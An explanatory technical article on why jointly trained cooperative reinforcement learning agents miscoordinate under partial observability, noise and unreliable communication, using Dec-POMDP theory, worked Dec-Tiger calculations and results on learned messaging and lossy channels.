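# Why jointly trained agents fail to coordinate under partial observability and noise

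## How agents are trained together and then act apart

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to increase a shared reward. An agent here is any program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller, a network router or a unit in a computer game. The agents usually learn in a simulator, where the training software can combine all their observations. Once deployed, however, a robot on a factory floor has its own camera and its own record of the last few minutes, and it may have no reliable link to its teammates.

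Agents trained together often coordinate well in the simulator but badly once each has to act on its own limited, noisy view. Researchers have offered five explanations. They disagree about whether the fault lies in the task, the training method or the conditions of use, but they work with the same model of a team and the same few training methods.

### The model of a team

The shared model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) builds the model from the following parts, illustrated here with two robots carrying a long crate through a warehouse.

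- A finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n. In the warehouse n is 2.
- A set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment: where both robots are, how the crate is tilted, where every obstacle stands. A probability distribution b₀ gives the chance of each starting state.
- A set of actions for each agent. One action from every agent makes up a joint action, a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
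- A transition function T, which gives the probability that joint action a in state s leads to the next state s′.
- A reward function R(s, a), which yields a single number for the whole team.
- A set of observations for each agent, such as the possible readings of one robot's camera.
- An observation function O, which gives the probability of each joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) once the joint action has led to s′. Agent i receives only its own component, oᵢ.
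- A horizon, which is the number of steps until the end, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses one or the other.

At every step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, the state changes, the team earns a reward and each agent receives its own observation. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) specify that agents do not see one another's actions. The agents also do not see the reward while they execute their policies, because it can reveal something about the state, and the model requires all such information to come through the observations.

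What remains to each agent is its local history, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far: hᵢ = (aᵢ,₀, oᵢ,₀, aᵢ,₁, oᵢ,₁, …). A local policy πᵢ is a rule that turns this history into an action, or into a probability for each action. The joint policy π is the set of all the local policies, and it gives a joint action the probability

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ),

where h is the joint history, that is, all the local histories together. The product is the mathematical form of acting apart: no factor contains another agent's history. The value of a joint policy is the total reward it earns on average, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, for a finite horizon, at least one of the best joint policies involves no randomness, so a team can leave out dice-rolling without giving up any reward.

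Some researchers simplify the problem by having each agent act only on its latest observation. Amato advises against this for most tasks because such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. If every agent could see the full state, agents would not need histories. A planner could find the best joint action for each state and assign each agent its part.

### Three places where chance enters

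Observation noise is randomness in what agents perceive, as when a traveller mishears a platform number over a loudspeaker. Transition noise is randomness in how the world responds to an action, as when the same pressure on the brake stops a car at different distances on an icy road. Initial-state noise is randomness in how an episode begins, such as the shuffle before a hand of cards. In the model, these are part of O, T and b₀ respectively.

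A limited view is different from a noisy one. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of a robot whose laser range-finder may be perfectly accurate, but which still can't tell two situations apart because an object is outside the sensor's field of view.

The sources of chance also interact, because observation noise can affect the best achievable performance only when the starting state or the transitions are random. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMACv2* that if both are deterministic, some open-loop policy is optimal. An open-loop policy chooses actions by time step and ignores observations, so observation noise doesn't affect a team that follows one, however severe the noise is. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, treat noisy observations and varied initial states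 as a joint challenge and regard both as common in real applications.

### Training with more information than the agents will have

Most researchers in the field train agents by centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). The learning algorithm may use the true state or the data of all agents, but it must produce policies that each agent can run using only its own local history. The idea predates reinforcement learning. Amato traces it to work on team decisions in the 1950s, in which an analyst derives one solution for the whole team and then assigns each member a part. To his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He applies the term to any method that uses information or coordination during training that will be missing at execution.

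CTDE is a compromise between central control and independent learning. Under central control, a single controller runs the whole team even after training. This requires fast, unlimited and error-free communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Under independent learning, each agent learns entirely by itself, while its teammates' behaviour keeps changing because they are learning too. The main CTDE methods fall into two families.

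One family of methods learns a value for the team and builds it from a separate part for each agent. The team value Q(h, a) is the expected total future reward if the team takes joint action a after joint history h and then follows its policy. Value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate it with a sum, Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ). During training, the algorithm compares this sum with the reward received plus the estimated value of the next step, and adjusts all the parts together to reduce the difference. QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, whose weights cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's Qᵢ never lowers the team value. Another network computes those weights from the true state. During execution, each agent uses only its own Qᵢ and takes the action with the highest value.

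That last step is safe only under a condition called Individual-Global-Max (IGM): each agent's own best action, taken together, must form the joint action that the team value ranks highest. In symbols,

argmaxₐ Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, ·), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, ·)),

where argmax stands for the action that gives the largest value. Suppose one agent scores "left" at 3 and "right" at 1, while the other scores "left" at 2 and "right" at 5. The largest possible sum is 8, from "left" for the one and "right" for the other, and those are the actions the two would pick separately. A sum always has this property, and so does QMIX's mixture. Neither can represent every task, however, and both may go wrong where the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment, a limit that belongs to the third explanation. Amato also cautions against reading a single Qᵢ as a forecast of reward;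 only the combination approximates one.

The other family trains the policies directly, under the guidance of a central critic. Each agent has an actor, a network that turns its local history into action probabilities. The critic is a learned estimate of future reward that takes in information from the whole team, and developers discard it when training ends. In the basic version, the update for agent i follows the gradient

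∇J = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ],

where J is the team's expected total reward. It makes an action more likely in proportion to the critic's estimate for it. The estimate Q depends on everyone's history, while πᵢ depends on one. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) applies the scheme to continuous actions such as a steering angle, and in its original form also covers agents that compete, with a separate critic for each. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) deals with the question of who earned the shared reward. It holds the teammates' actions fixed, averages the critic's estimate over everything the agent might have done instead, and subtracts that average from the estimate for what the agent did. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one update can move a policy from its previous version. It performs very well on the standard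 benchmarks, according to Amato.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual defence of central critics, which is that the critic can legitimately use extra information as long as the policies do not rely on it, because nobody uses the critic at execution. Amato agrees if the critic's inputs include the agents' histories. But he calls the method unsound if the true state replaces the histories, as in COMA's original version, and this is the main point of the second explanation.

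Both families have to handle histories that grow at every step, and they commonly do so with a recurrent network. The network compresses the local history into a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates with each new observation. Phan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which recurrent networks did better than networks that received raw observations or uncompressed histories. Amato, however, thinks a recurrent network is usually not enough, because the learner has to work out which parts of the past matter using only a noisy and often sparse reward.

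Agents also cannot access each other's memory of this kind. Many implementations use parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network and learn from each other's data, but two copies that have received different observations still hold different hidden states.

### What miscoordination is

Miscoordination is a loss that arises because the agents' actions do not fit each other, even where each action is reasonable given what its agent has seen. For example, if a phone call drops and both people ring back at once, both get the engaged tone. Each acted reasonably, but the call would have gone through if one of them had waited.

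Oliehoek and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a common signal. Each agent knows only its own observations and actions, so the agents have no shared information on which to base matching choices. They stress that this problem adds to the ordinary uncertainty about the world. If agents could exchange all their observations instantly and without penalty, they might still not know the true state, but they would share the same uncertainty about it.

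Coordination failure differs from individual error. A caller who dials a wrong number has made a mistake given what he knows, and better judgement would have prevented it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because what is reasonable for one agent depends partly on what it can expect of the other. Coordination failure also differs from conflict of interest, as when one of the two people is glad to be rid of the call. A Dec-POMDP rules out such conflict because all its agents share one reward, so a team can fail badly without any member having a reason to want that. For self-interested agents, *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) points to the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own utility function.

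### The two-agent tiger game

The literature has a standard toy problem for all this, the decentralised tiger problem or Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a treasure, with even odds on which is which. At each step an agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, and it cannot see what its partner does. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the left or on the right, and each hears correctly 85% of the time, independently of the other. Listening costs 1 per agent. The team receives these rewards:

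| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Versions of the tiger problem differ on what happens after an agent opens a door. Phan and colleagues end the episode there. In the version that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, play continues with the tiger behind a random door, and the agents never notice whether they met it. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs*, a 2014 paper on planning, adds that if either agent opened a door, both hear left or right at random, so a sound is informative only if both listened.

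The game is small but has every part of the model: two agents, two states, and three actions and two observations for each agent. The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of decisions. By Karabulut and Braun's count, an agent that makes two decisions has 27 deterministic policies to choose from. By their formula, an agent that makes four has more than 14 million.

The rewards make it possible to tell the kinds of failure apart. After one round of listening, both agents have heard correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and both have misheard with probability of about 2%. In the remaining 25.5% of cases, their evidence points to different doors. If each then opens the door it believes to be safe, they open different doors and lose 100. This loss is miscoordination, because each agent has followed its own evidence. An agent commits an individual error if it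 opens the door behind which it has just heard the tiger, with no other evidence to go on. If both mishear and open the tiger's door together, their actions are coordinated, and the loss of 50 is bad luck caused by observation noise.

### Five explanations

The first explanation is that information is split between the agents. Even under the best possible joint policy, which is extremely hard to compute, each agent must act without some of what the team as a whole knows. The second is that training relies on a state the agents will not see when they act, and so favours actions that suit someone who knows that state. The third is that noise and teammates' random exploration mislead the agents as they learn, so they come to avoid a good joint action because it often went badly while the others were still exploring. The fourth is that agents memorise arbitrary conventions that work only while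 every partner keeps to them. The fifth is that deployment differs from training, so policies that worked together under the old sensors, delays or partners no longer do so under the new ones.

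## First explanation: the information is split between agents

According to the first explanation, part of the loss would remain even if training worked perfectly. In some tasks, even the best local policies earn less reward than a team could by pooling its members' observations. A better learning algorithm cannot recover the difference, because an agent would need information that only another agent has. The tiger game is small enough to check this by hand.

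### The tiger game in two steps

Suppose the game lasts two steps. If the agents open a door immediately, with no evidence, their best option is to open the same one, which gives +20 or −50 with equal probability, or −15 on average. So both listen first, for a reward of −2. As given earlier, the probability is 0.7225 that both hear correctly, 0.0225 that both mishear and 0.255 that they hear opposite things.

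With one step left, agents that could pool their observations would open the door away from the sound whenever they had both heard the same thing. Those cases contribute 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 = 13.325 to the expected reward. If they had heard opposite sounds, the tiger would be equally likely to be behind either door. The expected reward would then be −15 for opening the same door, (9 − 101)/2 = −46 for opening one door while the partner listens, and −100 for opening different doors. Listening again is better, at −2, so these cases contribute 0.255 × (−2) = −0.51. The total expected reward for the last step is 13.325 − 0.51 = 12.815 if the agents pool their observations.

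Agents that cannot share what they hear might each open the door they believe to be safe. When they hear the same sound, they do as well as the pooled team, but they open different doors when the sounds differ. Under this policy, the expected reward for the last step is 13.325 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175, compared with −2 if both listen again.

Each agent can take one of three actions for each of the two sounds, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 rules per agent and 81 pairs of rules. In the best pair, both agents listen whatever they have heard. In the second-best pair, one agent always listens and the other opens the right-hand door if it has heard the tiger on the left, and otherwise listens. Opening alone after one sound has an expected reward of 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5, and this happens half the time, so the pair averages (−7.5 − 2)/2 = −4.75. Phan and colleagues also give listening as the optimal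 decision at the second step. Over the whole game, the best separate agents score −4, against +10.8 for a pair that pools its observations after the first step.

The best pair of local rules doesn't actually produce any miscoordination here. The agents avoid it by never opening a door, and the split in their information costs them the treasure instead. A third step changes this. Oliehoek and colleagues report an optimal value of 5.1908 for three steps, and one simple policy reaches exactly that figure: each agent listens twice and opens a door only if it has heard the same side both times. An agent hears correctly twice with probability 0.7225, mishears twice with probability 0.0225 and hears one sound from each side with probability 0.255. Multiplying these for the two agents gives the following outcomes at the third step:

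| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the safe door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.440 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

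The contributions add up to 9.191, and the four earlier acts of listening subtract 4. Even with the best possible local policies, the agents open different doors in about 3% of games, and in another 38% one opens a door while the other listens. A pair that listened twice, pooled all four sounds and followed the majority would average about 13.0.

This is the strongest form of the argument that some miscoordination is due to a limit and not a learning defect. But the limit doesn't explain every failure. If a trained team scores −12 on the last step of the two-step game, something other than split information must have gone wrong, because local rules worth −2 were available to it.

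### Why a belief about the state is not enough

An agent working alone with a limited view normally keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every observation. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the agent's next decision. The equivalent for a team is a joint belief, but computing it requires every agent's actions and observations, which no single agent has during execution.

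An agent could instead form a belief about the state from its local history alone. Suppose it has heard the tiger once, on the left, and is 85% sure that the right-hand door is safe. If its partner is certain to open that door, opening it too is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = +9.5, while listening is worth −7.5. If its partner is certain to listen, opening the door is worth −7.5 and listening −2. The agent's best action therefore depends on what its partner will do, even when its belief about the tiger stays the same.

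What the partner will do depends on its policy and on what it has heard. An agent therefore needs a belief about the state and its teammates' histories together:

bᵢ(s, h₋ᵢ) = P(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where h₋ᵢ stands for the histories of all the other agents and π₋ᵢ for their policies. For the agent that has heard the tiger on the left, there are four combinations. With probability 0.7225 the tiger is on the left and the partner has heard it there, and with probability 0.0225 the tiger is on the right but the partner has misheard it too. The two combinations in which the partner has heard the opposite side have a probability of 0.1275 each. Given the partner's rule, the agent can now score every action. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a planner that works this way: once it fixes the teammates' policies, it can treat the state and their observation histories as one larger state and solve an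 ordinary single-agent problem.

The number of histories a teammate might have grows exponentially with time. An agent's belief about those histories is also correct only for particular policies, and its teammates need beliefs about it in turn. If each agent models the others during execution, it must also model their models of it, and so on without end. Planners avoid this regress by fixing the whole joint policy in advance, but then they have to find policies that work well together. For the same reason, Oliehoek and colleagues show, the optimal value of a joint action after a given history can be defined before the final step only if the agents' policies up to that point are specified. Those policies determine which other histories were possible.

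Improving one agent at a time does not reliably solve this, because it guarantees only a joint policy that no single agent can improve. Suppose both agents always open the right door, for an average reward of −15. Neither can gain by changing alone. Even an agent that has heard the tiger on the right expects −39.5 if it also opens the right door, −84.5 if it listens and −100 if it opens the left door. The method may therefore stop at this policy, 13 points short of what local policies can achieve. This shortfall comes from the search method, and a better one would remove it.

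### What more information would be worth

The last step of the two-step game has a different value for each assumption about what the agents know when they choose:

| What the agents know | Value of the last step |
|---|---|
| The true state | +20 |
| Everyone's observations so far | +12.815 |
| Their own observations, and everyone else's one step late | −2 |
| Their own observations only | −2 |

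Oliehoek and colleagues prove that this order, Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP, holds for Dec-POMDPs with a finite horizon. It runs from agents that never share their observations to agents that see the full state. The proof treats the lower three values as those of teams that share their observations after a delay of k steps. With k = 0 the agents share everything immediately, and with k equal to the length of the game they never share anything in time to use it. A shorter delay can't reduce the optimal value, because the agents could always ignore the shared observations until the longer delay had passed. In the table, sharing one step late gives the same value as never sharing only because each agent has heard a single sound, which the others have not yet received.

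Moving from the true state to pooled observations lowers the value by 7.2 points because of noise, since even the two sounds together may be wrong. Moving from pooled to separate observations lowers it by another 14.8 because the information is split. This second loss depends heavily on the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty for opening different doors were 50 instead of 100, acting on one's own evidence would be worth 13.325 − 12.75 = +0.575 and would be better than listening. Oliehoek and colleagues found similar variation in a task where two robots have to meet on a small grid. Values that assumed better-informed agents were close to the true optimum after some histories and well above it after others.

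Values computed for a better-informed team can also rank actions wrongly. The second explanation begins with the case where training relies on the true state. Pooled observations cause a subtler error. When agents share everything they see, an action that helps them work out what their teammates have seen has no extra value, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that it may be very useful to agents that act separately.

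### How hard the best local policies are to find

Trying 81 pairs of rules is easy, but *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that finding the best local policies is, in general, much harder than finding the best policy for one controller. For two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether any joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP earns at least a given number K on average over a horizon T smaller than the number of states. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

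For a single agent that sees the state, the same question is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. For a single agent with a partial view, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can settle the question, but that is already true for one agent with a partial view. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the step from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, and adds that a channel that made all observations public would remove that step. Nobody has yet proved that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP, although most theorists expect it.

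The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle asks whether a given set of square tile types can cover an n × n floor, with a given type in the first corner and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the game, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent then names a tile type. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct floor and −1 if they could not. For example, the agents must name the same type if they were shown the same square, and compatible types if their squares are neighbours. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of scoring 0 only if they agree beforehand on a correct design for the entire floor. The environment reveals each square's position one bit at a time, so even a 1,024 × 1,024 floor needs only 40 steps before the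 agents answer. A single controller that saw both squares could name two compatible types without a design for the whole floor.

Complexity and lost information are separate limits, and a game can have one without the other. The two-step tiger game is trivial to solve, yet the team scores 14.8 points less when the information is split. In the tiling game, if a correct floor exists, separate agents can score 0, the same as a central controller, so the split doesn't lower their score once somebody has found the design. NEXP-completeness therefore doesn't measure how much reward the best local policies lose.

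### Whether worst-case hardness matters for ordinary tasks

Bernstein and colleagues describe their result as worst-case analysis, and a practitioner may reasonably object that real tasks don't have the structure of a tiling puzzle. The tiling game partly supports this objection. On the 1,024 × 1,024 floor, two randomly chosen squares are hardly ever the same or neighbours, and the first agent's square is hardly ever the corner, so agents that name tiles at random lose less than four millionths of a point on average. All the difficulty lies in eliminating that loss, which few engineers would consider worth the effort. This does not prove that good approximations are always easy to find, since another game could have larger penalties for mistakes.

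Many tasks also have a structure that makes them easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of decentralised problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. They studied cases where the agents' transitions or observations are independent, or where the team has a goal to reach, and gave two algorithms that solve useful classes of goal-oriented problems optimally in polynomial time. However, Oliehoek and colleagues say that independence assumptions severely restrict where such models apply, because one agent's actions must not affect how another agent's local state changes. This condition excludes tasks such as two robots carrying the same crate.

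Exact planning for even a small problem can take anywhere from under a second to several days. Oliehoek and colleagues tested an exact search on the tiger game, which has only two states. The search discards unfinished plans once an optimistic estimate shows they cannot lead to the best plan. It solved the three-step game in less than a third of a second. The four-step game took five days when the estimates came from full-state values, and the search examined about 37.5 billion partial plans. The same game took about 100 minutes with tighter estimates from pooled observations, and about 53 minutes with those from a one-step delay. Later exact planners are faster.

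Approximate planning did much better. This method builds a policy in a single forward sweep, keeping only the best one or few candidates at each step. In all the same paper's experiments, keeping at most two candidates was enough to find the optimal policy when the estimates were based on pooled or one-step-delayed observations. In one task, two firefighters face a row of three houses, and each can see flames only at its own location. A good local plan sends one to the middle house, where it helps stop the fire spreading to either side. The other starts at the third house, stays if it sees flames and goes to the first house if it does not. Neither has to guess much about the other, because the plan gives them different jobs.

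The objection is therefore valid against the broad claim that teams fail because Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, since ordinary tasks may be easy to solve well. It doesn't affect the argument from the tiger game, which is about how much reward the best local policies can get and holds however fast the computer is.

### A coordinator that knows only what everyone knows

Agents often share some information, even if they do not share all of it. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis use this in the common-information approach, which they set out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). They split each agent's information into a common part c, which all agents know, and a private part pᵢ. They then imagine a coordinator that knows only c. At each step the coordinator chooses a prescription γᵢ for every agent, which is a rule that maps private information to an action.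 Agent i looks up its own private information and does what the rule prescribes:

aᵢ = γᵢ(pᵢ).

The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because its choice depends only on the common information c and every agent can compute the same prescriptions. The problem now has a single decision-maker, which can keep a belief about the state and everyone's private information, P(s, p₁, …, pₙ | c), and plan with dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. The agents no longer have to model one another's models in an endless regress, because they all compute the same belief.

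After the agents in the tiger game have listened, they share only the rules and the time step. At the second step, the coordinator has to choose one of nine rules for each agent, which gives the 81 pairs worked through above. At the third step, an agent could have heard any of four sequences of sounds, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules for each agent and 6,561 pairs. At the fourth, there are 43 million pairs. The approach therefore doesn't avoid the complexity result when nothing is shared. But if each agent learned the other's sound one step late, its private information would never exceed one sound, and the coordinator would never have to choose among more than 81 pairs at each step.

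The method is therefore most useful where agents pool their histories with a delay or at regular intervals. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), a tutorial, lists earlier versions of the idea for several such arrangements. For example, if the two warehouse robots exchanged all their data every ten steps, everything up to the last exchange would be common and only the data since then would be private. This assumes that the exchange never fails, and unreliable messages create further problems.

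*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a neural network to act as the coordinator. The network takes in a public belief, computed from what everyone has seen, and selects rules that map private observations to actions. The method suits Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. All the players see each move and know the rule behind it, so they can use Bayes' theorem to infer what the player who made it saw, and update the public belief. Agents in the tiger game cannot make this inference because they cannot see each other act.

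### Learned beliefs

Other researchers have each agent learn its own belief from data. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, share Amato's doubts about recurrent networks that learn from reward alone, and add that such networks provide no measure of uncertainty. They train beliefs and policies in separate stages. In the first stage, agents acting at random collect a small set of local histories, each labelled with the true state. A generative network for each agent learns from these to produce likely states for a given history. In the second stage, the agents learn their policies from local data alone, with the average of several states drawn from the network as an extra input. The true state is no longer available, so policy learning does not depend on a central critic.

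Pritz and Leung report faster convergence and better final performance on grid-world tasks that they designed to limit the agents' view in different ways. In one task, treasures lie in three corners, only one gives a reward, and an oracle in the fourth corner reveals which one for a single time step. All agents receive the same observation, so success there is evidence that the method helps agents remember, but is little evidence that it helps when information is split between them. Other tasks give agents different information or require them to coordinate. Like earlier work, the method assumes that the environment is deterministic.

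Its beliefs cover the state but not the teammates' histories. In the tiger game, a perfect network of this kind would give an agent that has heard one sound on the left a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is there. The agent could already calculate that, and it still could not tell whether to open the door. The random data may cause a further problem where teammates can change the state, because the right belief then depends on how they behave, and they will stop acting at random once they have learned. Pritz and Leung cite other models that learn beliefs about teammates' observations and policies, which is closer to what the tiger game requires. With a perfect belief of that sort, the two agents would know to listen again and would lose 2 points on the last step instead of 12. They would still be almost 15 points short of a team that could compare what it had heard.

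## Sending messages when messages can fail

The agents could recover those 15 points by communicating. In the tiger game, one bit from each agent is enough because there are only two sounds. In larger tasks, nobody can list every useful message in advance, so researchers let the agents learn their own messages in the simulator. Outside the simulator, the channel may lose, delay or garble those messages.

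### How agents learn what to send

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two methods that shaped much of the later work. In one of them, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is another kind of action. Each agent estimates a value for every message it could send, as it does for every move, and usually picks the one with the highest value. But a message earns a reward only if the receiver already knows how to use it. In the paper's example, two agents each see a random digit, 0 or 1. The first agent can send one bit to the second, which must choose between two actions, and the right choice depends on both digits. Until the second agent has learned to use the bit, success and failure follow either message equally often, so both messages are worth zero on average and the sender has nothing to learn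 from.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training, so a message is a real number passed directly from one network to the other. When the receiver's estimate of future reward is wrong, the algorithm traces the error back through the message into the sender's network and adjusts both networks. At execution, the agents send only a 1 if the number is positive and a 0 otherwise. To prepare them for this, the algorithm adds random noise to the number during training, which Foerster and colleagues found essential, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The sender can communicate reliably through the noise only by using numbers far from zero, so rounding them at execution loses little information.

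They tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle about prisoners in isolated cells. Each day the warden takes one prisoner at random to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has now been there, which frees them all if true and kills them all if false. With three prisoners, both methods learned the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. From the third day on, DIAL's agents used the switch to record whether one or two of them had visited. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared parameters did best, while RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate.

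Later designs also learn how much weight an agent should give each teammate. In *SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), each agent encodes its observation as a list of numbers. From these lists, receiver i computes a query qᵢ and each teammate j computes a key kⱼ. The teammate's contribution gets a weight proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the lists, so the same teammate can have different weights for different receivers. On five tasks, SACHI matched or beat the best of twelve rival methods. By its equations, an agent needs its teammates' encoded observations before it can act, so a real team would have to transmit them at every step, although Gupta and colleagues describe the execution as decentralised.

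Agents can also exchange beliefs instead of a learned code. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025), each agent updates its probability for every state from its own observation, then combines the result with its neighbours' beliefs. The paper proves that the resulting policies are close to optimal if the state changes slowly and any two agents are linked, directly or through others. The method therefore suits slowly changing problems, such as maintaining a network of machines, better than fast ones, such as two robots carrying a crate.

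### What a bad channel does to a learned protocol

Researchers have studied imperfect channels less than the messages themselves, according to the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent trained on a perfect channel has never had to act without a message. When a message is lost, engineers usually substitute zeros, but zero may already mean something. In DIAL's one-bit code, for example, a lost message would look exactly like a real 0. A delayed message causes a different error because it describes a position the sender has since left.

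*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) measured how message loss affected reward in a pursuit task. A version of MADDPG with full communication averaged a reward of 75.9 on a perfect channel. When message loss depended on the distance between agents, the average fell to 19.5 under the lightest setting and 1.5 under the heaviest. When the channel instead switched at random between good and bad states, the average fell only to 54.4. The paper suggests that the bad spells may have been too short or too rare to disrupt communication when it mattered.

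The effect in these figures is large but imprecise, with standard deviations ranging from about 80% to more than 300% of the average. One baseline also looks wrong. Agents that never communicate scored 5.2 on the perfect channel and 71.2 under the heaviest distance-based loss, although the channel should make no difference to them.

*Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of delaying every message by one to five steps. One test used a combat scenario from the computer game StarCraft in which a scout has to guide ten attackers to an enemy. TGCNet, a method designed for instant messages, won 66% of games when most delays were mild and 45% when they were severe, even though it had trained under the same delays.

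Gao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what delay can cost:

loss ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ) × E[ Σₜ γᵗ √(Dₜ / 2) ].

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and Dₜ measures how far the receiver's action probabilities at step t differ from those it would have with an up-to-date message. If the old message leads to the same choices, Dₜ is zero and the delay does not reduce reward. The limit is very loose. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and a small difference of Dₜ = 0.02 at every step, it comes to 2,000, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 in total reward.

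### Why confirmations never settle the matter

Having the receiver confirm each message sent over a lossy channel can't bring certainty, as an old puzzle about two generals shows. Their armies stand on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone is destroyed. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack unless he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, so he needs a confirmation too.

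No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some protocol worked, and take the version that needs the fewest delivered messages before both generals attack. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other must then attack even if the message is lost, or the first would attack alone. The protocol therefore works without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. The only protocols left are those in which the generals attack without any messages or never attack.

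Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, traced the problem to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An attack that is certain to be simultaneous requires common knowledge that it will happen. They proved that messages which might not arrive can never create this common knowledge, even if they all arrive. Delay alone is less serious if the agents share a clock. A message guaranteed to arrive within five steps of a known sending time becomes common knowledge once those five steps have passed.

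*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players willing to take a small risk may do no better than the generals, who demand certainty. Two players each choose a safe or a bold action. Both receive M if they both choose the right action, which is usually the safe one but is the bold one in a less likely situation. In either situation, a player who is bold alone loses L, which is more than M, while the other player loses nothing. Only the first player learns which situation they are in. If it is the less likely one, his computer notifies the other player's computer, and the two computers confirm each other's messages until one gets lost, which happens to each message with a small probability ε.

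Rubinstein started with a second player who has received nothing. This player is probably in the usual situation, so he plays safe. A first player whose notification brought no reply knows that either the notification was lost, with probability ε, or the reply was, with probability (1 − ε)ε. A lost notification is slightly more likely. If ε is 0.1, it accounts for 1/1.9, or about 53%, of such cases. So the second player has probably received nothing and will play safe, and since L exceeds M, the first player should play safe too. The same comparison applies after every further confirmation. If the first player plays safe in the usual situation, the only equilibrium is for both players always to play safe, even after a hundred messages.

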